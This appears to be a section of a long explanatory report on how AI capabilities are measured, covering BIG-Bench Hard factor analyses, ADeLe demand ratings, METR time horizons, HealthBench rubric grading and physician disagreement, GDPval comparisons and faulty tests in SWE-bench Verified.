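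Kearns used results for 4,395 openly available language models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between scores on pairs of groups was 0.64, and 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network, and the usual measure of its size). Size therefore explains only part of why the scores rise together.

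The structured capabilities model is:

*B*′ = *L*[*w* log *n*] + *E*

*B*′ contains the scores, transformed to correct for guessing and to turn the S-shaped relation between ability and score into a straight line. *n* is the number of parameters, and *w* sets how strongly it affects each ability. *L* sets how much each group of questions draws on each ability, and *E* is the remaining error, including effects specific to particular question groups.

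In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the question groups shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

The thesis contains evidence against that explanation. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. The structured model did better on two measures that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worse on the measures of fit alone.

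Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a new kind of question. For each of the 19 groups, Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18, related them to the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining group, and then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for predictions from size alone.

The improvement over the earlier method was not statistically significant. The paired *t*-test that Nananukul and Kejriwal used gives a *t* of only about 1.4 when the two methods are compared group by group. About 70% of the improvement came from one group, questions about sequences of events in time.

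The transformation also assumes that all questions within a group are equally difficult. A group that resembled Test A would violate this assumption, but the estimates would not distinguish it from a group that resembled Test B. The factors are unlabeled, so a person still has to look at the questions and decide whether a factor represents reasoning, knowledge or something else.

### Rating what each item demands

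*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) presents 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one kind of demand. In this method, called ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), the language model GPT-4o uses the rubrics to rate every item from 0 (no demand) to 5.

Five of the scales cover knowledge: everyday facts and customs, the natural sciences, the social sciences, formal sciences such as mathematics, and applied fields such as medicine. Eleven cover abilities, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning, critical thinking and judging what one does and doesn't know. The remaining two rate how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would take to complete it. Zhou and colleagues also measure how hard it is to guess the answer.

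These invented ratings show how the scales might separate three items from earlier sections:

| Scale | Heparin item | Chest-pain item | Parcel item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied fields | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Logical reasoning | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The heparin and chest-pain items would both count as "medical questions", but only the second requires much reasoning. With these ratings, an item can score high on both recall and reasoning, whereas the medical labels put each question in one category or the other.

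An ability profile combines the ratings with a model's results to give the model's ability on each scale. Zhou and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success at each level of demand on a scale. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For example, a model that solves 72% of items at level 3 of logical reasoning and 41% at level 4 has an ability of about 3.7 on that scale.

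A curve for one scale can still mislead if other demands rise with it. If most items at level 4 of logical reasoning also require specialist knowledge, a model that lacks the knowledge will appear to reason badly. Comparing items with similar knowledge ratings but different reasoning ratings reduces this problem.

Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 63 tasks and 15 language models, and found that several benchmarks did not match their descriptions. A benchmark based on civil service exams, which is supposed to test logical reasoning, also required specialist knowledge and the ability to judge one's own knowledge. A low score on it is therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning. The questions in TimeQA, which tests reasoning about time, clustered around medium difficulty, so the benchmark couldn't show where a model's ability began or ended.

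Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate program that uses an item's demand ratings to predict whether a model will solve an item it has never attempted. The program did better than predictors that used a numerical summary of the item's text or a language model trained for the purpose. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on, which suggests that the ratings capture something more general than the style of particular benchmarks.

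### Whether the ratings depend on the rater

Because GPT-4o produced the ratings, they may reflect its judgments of difficulty rather than how hard the tasks are. Successful prediction only partly addresses this concern.

Suppose GPT-4o rated every item one level too low on logical reasoning. Each model's estimated ability would also be one level too low. Every prediction would stay the same, because the chance of success depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. Accurate predictions can therefore show that the ratings put items in a useful order, but not that items rated level 4 match the rubric's description of that level.

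The scales could also measure something other than what their names suggest. Thapa and colleagues' medical labels partly reflected question length. If GPT-4o similarly rated longer items higher for logical reasoning, those ratings might still predict failure well, because models often do worse on long items. The profile would then show a weakness in reasoning even though length caused the failures.

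GPT-4o could also overlook difficulties it can't handle itself. For example, a question with a subtle trap looks easy to anyone who misses the trap. This problem matters most for hard benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4o failed nearly every question.

*Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small, representative samples of benchmark items. But it also gets its ratings from GPT-4o, so it isn't an independent check. A better check would have experts and a model from another company rate the same items without seeing any results, then rebuild the profiles from each set of ratings. If a benchmark looked like a test of reasoning under one set of ratings and a test of knowledge under another, its low scores would need another explanation.

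Despite these weaknesses, rating an item's text has a clear advantage over estimating its difficulty from models' failures, because it can help researchers find wrong answer keys. *Scales++* uses GPT-4o to rate each item from its prompt and a rubric, so an easy question with a wrong answer key should get low ratings even though every model fails it. That mismatch gives researchers a reason to recheck the item. If they estimated difficulty from the failures, the question would just look hard.

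### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR measures a task's complexity by how long it takes a person, so the measure doesn't depend on a model's rating. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. By 2026, METR's test suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a few seconds of work to about 30 hours, and a program marks most of the results.

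METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

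These people know the relevant field but not the particular project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so part of the measured time is spent getting oriented.

Each AI model attempts each task about six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time in minutes, *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

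The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. This is the item response model with log₂ *t* as the difficulty, *β* as the discrimination and *α*/*β* as the ability. Each doubling of the human time *t* lowers the log odds by *β*.

The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time. At that point the left side is zero, so:

*t* = 2^(*α*/*β*)

For example, if *α* is 4.14 and *β* is 0.6, the horizon is 2^6.9 minutes, or about two hours. The model then has a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 35% chance on a four-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

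AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model works. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of all two-hour jobs, because the tasks come from only a few fields.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler relation between time and success, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by *H*, its 50% horizon, much as per-step errors add up in the Tower of Hanoi. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*H*), so its 80% horizon is about 0.32*H*, or 39 minutes for a model with a two-hour 50% horizon.

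### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by estimating each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models and allowing difficulty to change by a different amount with each doubling.

Over the whole range, longer tasks were clearly harder for the models. Between two and 30 minutes, though, length made little difference, and a 25-minute task was on average barely harder than a three-minute one. Raising the horizon from three to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

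Nguyen and Fithian also compared the bent curve with a version of METR's straight-line method on 12 measures, and the bent curve predicted held-out results better on all of them. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of these models' estimates moved outside METR's original 95% ranges. This matters less for current models, whose horizons are far longer, but it affects how fast the early models seem to have improved.

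They also found that repeated attempts at a task have the same result much more often than the usual method assumes. In 83% of cases, a model either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. If the chance of success depended only on the task's length and each attempt were independent, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. So METR's tasks resemble Test A more than their human times imply, and something besides length affects which tasks a model can do.

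Human time may predict AI success even less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend the method to video understanding, where human time and AI success were only weakly correlated. A separate group reported that human time was a similarly weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Length, messiness and judgement

A task can take a person a long time because it requires hard decisions, a lot of reading and typing, or looking up unfamiliar facts. The time alone doesn't show which of these is the reason.

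METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

This rule doesn't exclude long chains of easy steps. A person moving one disc per second without a break would need 12 days to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi. Measured by human time, that puzzle would almost certainly rank as harder than the river crossing with five pairs, which is short but requires a search.

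To capture differences between tasks other than length, Kwa and colleagues rated them for "messiness". They listed 16 properties that make real work less tidy than a test, such as limited resources, a novel situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has. The average was only 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8.

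Models did worse on messy tasks than predicted from how long the tasks take humans. Each additional messy property was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. Human time therefore doesn't account for everything that makes a task hard for AI. But success rates rose over time at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks.

Messiness is also an imperfect measure of how much judgement a task requires. A task with a limited budget may require careful choices, while one that involves real-time coordination may just suit the scaffold badly. To isolate judgement, researchers would need pairs of tasks that take people the same time and require the same facts and tools. One task would have an obvious next step throughout, and the other would require choosing between plausible approaches. If success fell more for models than for people on the second task, that would point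 to judgement as the cause.

Scores also depend on how the work is marked. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people assess the whole result than when automatic checks do. That could be because the agents judge poorly what matters in a piece of work, or only because the automatic checks covered less than the people did.

### The latest time horizons

The table shows how quickly METR's 50% horizons have grown.

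| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 4 minutes |
| o3 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. METR changed its task suite over this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

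Estimates of time horizons have become less certain as the horizons have grown. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The suite has few very long tasks, and the model could already do most of them. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The human times are least reliable for long tasks, which now matter most. METR lacked a valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, and Cotra notes that this happens more often with long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Accounting for people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out of the average, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

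The estimated growth rate was much steadier. In every version of that analysis, the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10%, because an error that affects all human times equally shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length could still change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that if METR assigned more skilled people to harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

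Changing the tasks can also change the estimated rate. METR (2026) found that, for models released since 2023, the doubling time was about 165 days with the original suite and 131 days with the revised one. For all models since 2019, it was about 196 days with both suites.

METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The new suite includes much longer tasks, which should help with the shortage at the top of the range, although METR had to estimate how long people would take to complete them.

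The update also includes tasks that depend more obviously on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show that a long horizon on software tasks doesn't guarantee success on open-ended work, but they don't measure judgement alone. Which evaluation METR would find useful depends partly on what its researchers have already tried and what they plan to do next. Giving the models that background, and having people from outside METR attempt the same task with and without it, would show how much of the failure came from missing context.

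In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

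Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on a broader index of capabilities. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's in subject, context and marking, as well as in the judgement they require. An employee may draw on months of experience with a project to finish a task in an hour, whereas METR's one-hour tasks are meant to be self-contained, so tasks that take people the same time can place very different demands on a model.

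## HealthBench: grading judgement with doctors' criteria

METR's staff had to decide for themselves whether the evaluations that models designed were useful, because nobody could list every useful design in an answer key. Many medical questions are hard to mark for the same reason. Suppose a patient writes:

> I'm 58 and I get dizzy when I stand up. It started after my doctor changed my tablets. Should I stop taking them?

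The patient doesn't say which tablets changed or whether they have fainted. Ten doctors could write good replies with hardly a sentence in common. Multiple-choice exams avoid this problem by listing the possible actions, but the list also shows the model what to consider.

In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, models write their own replies. Another model then marks each reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part.

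### From criteria to a score

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, some with patients and some with health workers. Each ends with a message that the model being tested has to answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of the conversations from physicians' specifications, and OpenAI filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency.

Each criterion describes something a reply might do and is worth between −10 and +10 points. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark in Chinese, counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or not met, with no partial credit.

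Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring formula:

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

Here is an invented reply to the patient above: "Your blood pressure tablets are causing this. Don't stop them without talking to your doctor. Until then, stand up slowly and drink plenty of water." The criteria are also invented.

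| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to contact the doctor before stopping the tablets | +7 | Yes |
| Asks which tablets changed | +8 | No |
| Names signs that need urgent care, such as fainting or chest pain | +9 | No |
| Suggests standing up slowly | +4 | Yes |
| Suggests drinking enough water | +2 | Yes |
| States a definite cause without knowing which tablets changed | −6 | Yes |
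| Tells the patient to stop the tablets at once | −10 | No |

The reply earns 7 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 7 points out of 30, or 23%. If it included a question about which tablets changed instead of naming a cause, it would score 21/30, or 70%. Adding a sentence about fainting and chest pain would raise the score to 100%. The model could lose all 23 points even if it can recall every relevant medical fact.

The penalties can also push a reply's score below zero. Ravichandran and colleagues raise negative scores to zero before averaging. OpenAI seems to apply that floor only to the final average. GPT-4o scored exactly 0.0% on the hardest part of HealthBench, and if the floor applied to each reply, nearly all 1,000 replies would have had to score zero or less to produce that result.

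Ravichandran and colleagues work for Synduct, which sells a medical assistant called DR. INFO. They compare its score of 68% with OpenAI's 46% for GPT-5. If they applied the floor to each reply and OpenAI did not, part of that lead comes from the difference in how the scores were calculated.

### Launch scores and the Hard subset

OpenAI published these scores for its models of 2024 and 2025:

| Model | All conversations | Hard | Consensus |
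|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

HealthBench Hard is another case of selection against models. It consists of 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because leading models did badly on them, and none of those models reached 32%. If o3 averaged 59.8% on all 5,000 HealthBench conversations and 31.6% on the Hard ones, it must have averaged about 67% on the other 4,000. The selection therefore produced a gap of about 35 points within one benchmark.

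A conversation can be hard because the medical situation is difficult, or because its criteria require things that few sensible replies would include. Selecting by score keeps both kinds. GPT-5 came out after the selection, and the same calculation gives a smaller gap of 26 points for it. Some of the difficulty may therefore have been specific to the earlier models, although GPT-5 may also have improved most on difficult cases.

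HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 criteria, which several physicians checked. They cover important behaviours such as referring emergencies. GPT-4o scored 89% on these criteria and 32% on the whole benchmark, so most of its lost points came from criteria written for individual conversations. Those criteria may be harder to meet, or they may reflect what one author happened to think of.

### HealthBench Professional and the latest scores

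HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their own work. In July 2026, the highest score listed on LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* page was 60.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

*InclusionMed* (November 2026) reports tests of 22 newer models. It also tested eight models, ranging from GPT-6 Astra to small models such as Qwen3.8 27B, on the original HealthBench, but dropped that benchmark because the scores no longer separated them well. If a benchmark can't separate models that differ so much in ability, the points they still lose probably depend on something other than general ability, such as style or disputed criteria.

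HealthBench Professional still separates them. This table shows scores by the kind of expertise a case requires, for four of the ten models that ranked highest overall and for the median of all ten:

| Expertise | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Median of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 69.1 |
| Medical understanding | 63.7 | 62.7 | 60.4 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
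| Evidence-based medicine | 62.4 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| Clinical decision-making | 63.6 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 51.2 | 55.5 |
| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 21.0 | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 42.6 | 47.0 |

GPT-6 Astra leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by only four points on medical understanding but by 41 on safety and ethics. Because the gap appears mainly in one category, a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain it. All ten models also scored lower on planning and carrying out treatment (median 53.0) than on assessment and diagnosis (59.1).

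### What the lost points contain

Comparing scores by type of criterion is a rough version of the open-book test. Ravichandran and colleagues used 100 conversations from HealthBench Hard to compare three medical assistants that retrieve medical sources before replying.

| Type of criterion | DR. INFO | OpenEvidence | Pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 59% | 54% |
| Communication | 81% | 56% | 64% |
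| Following instructions | 74% | 54% | 62% |
| Completeness | 64% | 39% | 29% |
| Context awareness | 63% | 35% | 28% |

Synduct tested its own product against competitors, so the ranking deserves little weight. But all three assistants did worst on the same two types of criteria, completeness and context awareness (which includes asking for missing details). Access to sources evidently didn't solve those problems. Some of the lost accuracy points may still come from facts the assistants failed to find.

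One published case from the Hard subset shows how heavily urgency can be weighted. A health worker writes that a patient with haemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting, is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has falling blood pressure. A reply earns 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it never tells the user to call for help.

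DR. INFO mentioned fluids but did not advise calling for help or give a dose, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, or −12%. With a call for help in the opening sentences, the same reply would have scored 17/25, or 68%, which is 80 percentage points higher. With the call for help further down, it would have avoided the penalty but missed the 10 points, for a score of 28%.

These criteria test judgement about urgency, but they count the same omission twice. They also assume that the user hasn't already called a colleague, which is unclear from the message.

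HealthBench only partly tests requests for context, because the model writes a single reply. In the tablets example, the model earns 8 points for asking which tablets changed but never has to use the answer. A model that asks routine questions in every reply could therefore earn points without recognizing which details matter.

Researchers could separate the causes of a low score by repeating the same conversations with different additions to the prompt: the medical facts behind the criteria, an instruction to ask for missing details, or an instruction to put urgent advice first. If the facts raised the score, the model had lacked them or failed to recall them. If a general instruction raised it, the model could already do what the criteria required but didn't do so by default.

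### How often physicians agree

To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether responses met the 34 consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, meaning a combination of conversation, response and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

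Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two people who each marked 77% as met at random would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than they would by chance but were far from unanimous.

OpenAI measured GPT-4.1's accuracy as a grader with the macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. A grader that marked every criterion as met would score only about 0.44, despite matching 77% of the physicians' judgements. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as physicians' agreement with one another. It can therefore replace a physician about as well as another physician could, but many judgements remain open to dispute.

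Physicians disagreed most about asking for context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), and least about expressing uncertainty (19.2%). The two skills they found hardest to mark consistently are also among those that a fact-based exam is least able to test.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% when medicine had no settled answer, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Clearer conversations might therefore make the grading more consistent, although the comparison doesn't appear to adjust for differences between the criteria that applied to each group.

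Little of the disagreement arises because some physicians are stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to inconsistent judgement of individual cases. This overstates the inconsistency. Their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad responses. Comparing the observed disagreement with the 35% expected by chance suggests that disagreement accounts for roughly 60% of the variation.

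### What disagreement does to a score

A simple model shows how inconsistent marking can distort a score. Suppose every judgement has the same chance *ε* of being wrong. Two independent graders then disagree with probability 2*ε*(1 − *ε*), and a disagreement rate of 22.5% implies an *ε* of about 13%. If a reply truly meets a share *m* of equally weighted positive criteria, its expected score is:

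*m*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *m*)*ε*

A perfect reply would score about 87%, and a real difference of 20 points between two models would shrink to about 15.

Actual errors are less evenly spread, because physicians mostly agree about clearly good replies and disagree about borderline ones. That is why GPT-5 could score 96% on Consensus. When a score is in the middle of the range, though, some of the missing points may reflect disagreement among physicians.

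Averaging over thousands of conversations removes random errors but not a preference shared by the physicians who wrote the criteria. If most of them valued thoroughness more than brevity, a larger benchmark would measure that preference more precisely.

### Long replies and short doctors

Longer replies have more chances to meet positive criteria. An extra sentence with a 10% chance of earning five points and a 1% chance of losing five raises the expected score, even if most readers would find it useless.

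HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts scores for length. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard* shows that such an adjustment raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 31.1% to 33.1%. The model's replies averaged 1,751 characters, or roughly 290 words.

Even the adjusted score is well below GPT-5's unadjusted 46.2% on the same subset a year earlier. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 40% and 42%. Shorter replies are a more plausible explanation than a steady decline in medical ability, which is unlikely given that OpenAI's models improved at almost everything else. Differences in the test setup could also have contributed.

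Length also complicates the comparison with doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians who wrote replies without AI scored lowest in OpenAI's tests. In September 2024, physicians could improve a model's replies by editing them. By April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians without editing. OpenAI later reported a similar result for HealthBench Professional. According to iatroX's *HealthBench Professional and the New Race to Benchmark Clinical AI Properly*, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, higher than physicians with unlimited time and web access.

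Doctors tend to write short answers. In *WHBench* (2026), a set of questions on women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A doctor might answer the patient with the tablets: "Don't stop them yet. Ring the surgery today so we can check the dose. If you faint or get chest pain, call an ambulance." Under the invented criteria, that reply earns 16 points (7 + 9), or 53%. It loses points for not asking which tablets changed, although the surgery would find that out during the call.

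The physicians' low scores show that someone with good medical judgement can do badly on HealthBench. The physicians weren't used to writing chatbot replies and had less reason than a model to cover every possible point. A fairer comparison would give physicians and models the same word limit and tell both what kind of reply the graders want.

### Criticism of the criteria

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's authors wrote and weighted the criteria by hand, without explaining why one point matters more than another or linking the criteria to medical evidence. In the tablets example, the nine points for the warning signs and the two for the water rest only on the author's opinion. Another doctor might leave out the water, because extra fluid can harm people with heart failure. *GAPS* proposes generating criteria automatically from clinical guidelines.

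Kaul and Khurshid (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that a benchmark based on expert opinion can't show that a model is better than the experts, and that guidelines have similar limits because people write them too. They want researchers to test models against what happened to real patients after treatment.

Data on patients' outcomes would help settle whether stopping a particular tablet is dangerous. They would be less useful for judging whether a reply asked the right question, since many replies could lead to the same outcome. The HealthBench paper accepts some subjectivity, calling disagreement among physicians "inherent in the exercise". Publishing the criteria lets others challenge them. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Shah, who works on MedHELM, another set of medical benchmarks, calls the public conversations and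 criteria "a great first step".

### Comparing finished work: GDPval

Graders can also judge work without a list of criteria. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

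Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original tests, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, with partial credit when only one called a tie. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

Work that loses a comparison can still be acceptable. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work better than the professional's in about 23% of their ratings and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. In most of the rest, they judged it acceptable but weaker.

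GDPval's prompts normally supply all the context a task needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. This resembles the weakness in context awareness on HealthBench, but GDPval's experts judged the finished work instead of checking whether the model asked particular questions.

Experts who compare whole pieces of work can reward a good approach that nobody expected when writing the criteria, and can ignore an omission that doesn't matter. Hiding the source of the work reduces bias for or against AI, but imperfectly, because some graders could probably recognize the models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

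Using several graders reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Suppose one of two pieces of work is better, there are no ties and each expert independently picks the better one with probability *q*. Two experts agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so 71% agreement implies a *q* of about 82%. A majority of three experts would then be right about 92% of the time. But if experts disagree because they value different things, adding graders would only measure how opinions are split.

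Human graders took over an hour for each comparison, and Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, with three graders judging each of three attempts. For 220 tasks, that is about 2,000 hours per model, or roughly one person's working year. A full run of HealthBench needs nearly 49,000 grading decisions, but a model can make them quickly and cheaply.

Automated grading has its own bias, however. GDPval's GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own output. HealthBench also uses an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, to grade OpenAI's models. *ClinConsensus* reduces this risk by pairing an OpenAI grader with one based on Alibaba's Qwen. HealthBench's developers could have several physicians grade a random sample of replies blind, then check whether GPT-4.1 gives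 some companies' models higher marks than the physicians do.

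## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro mark code by running tests on it. Programmers wrote most of these tests to confirm one particular solution to a problem, and audits in 2026 found that many of these tests reject other solutions that work.

### From a repaired fault to an item

Users of open-source software report faults by opening "issues" on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A programmer who fixes the fault submits a "pull request" containing the changed code and often some tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks what it does.

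SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns these records into benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and it writes a change to the code, called a patch. Marking software then runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. The first set failed before the original repair and passed after it, so it checks whether the patch fixes the fault. The second set passed both before and after, so it checks whether the patch breaks anything else. The model earns the point only if its patch passes every test in both sets.

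OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because some of the original tests rejected correct patches. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI, is meant to be harder. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and the repairs often change several files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) explains that people also wrote a list of requirements for each task and described any new functions the tests would use. This should leave the model less to guess.

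### The tasks that o3 could not reliably solve

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

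| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Over-narrow tests, which require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of requirements that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One task with over-narrow tests comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that give, for example, a variable's intended type. The user wanted the diagram to show the type, as in `a : String`.

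The programmer who made the repair put part of it in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name:

`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The task description never mentions `get_annotation`. A model could write an equivalent function called `read_type_hint`, or handle the hints inside an existing function, and the diagrams would be correct. But Python would fail to find `get_annotation` and stop with an error before running any test in the file.

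A task from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, has the second kind of fault. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` is meant to find whole numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The issue describes one bug, in which `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` misses *x* = 0, although 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. The original pull request fixed this bug and two others, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

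### How memory gets a model past a faulty test

A model can still pass faulty tests. One task from Django, a framework for building websites, has tests that require a new parameter (an input that changes what a function does) called `edit_only`. The task description doesn't explicitly ask for it, but GPT-5.2 solved the task. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1, which matches Django's release notes, and inferred that the code it was given might predate the addition.

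The faulty test turned a coding task partly into a recall task. GPT-5.2 still had to write working code, but an equally good programmer who had never seen the later version of Django would probably have failed. Faulty tests like this one give models that remember the fix an advantage by lowering the scores of the others.

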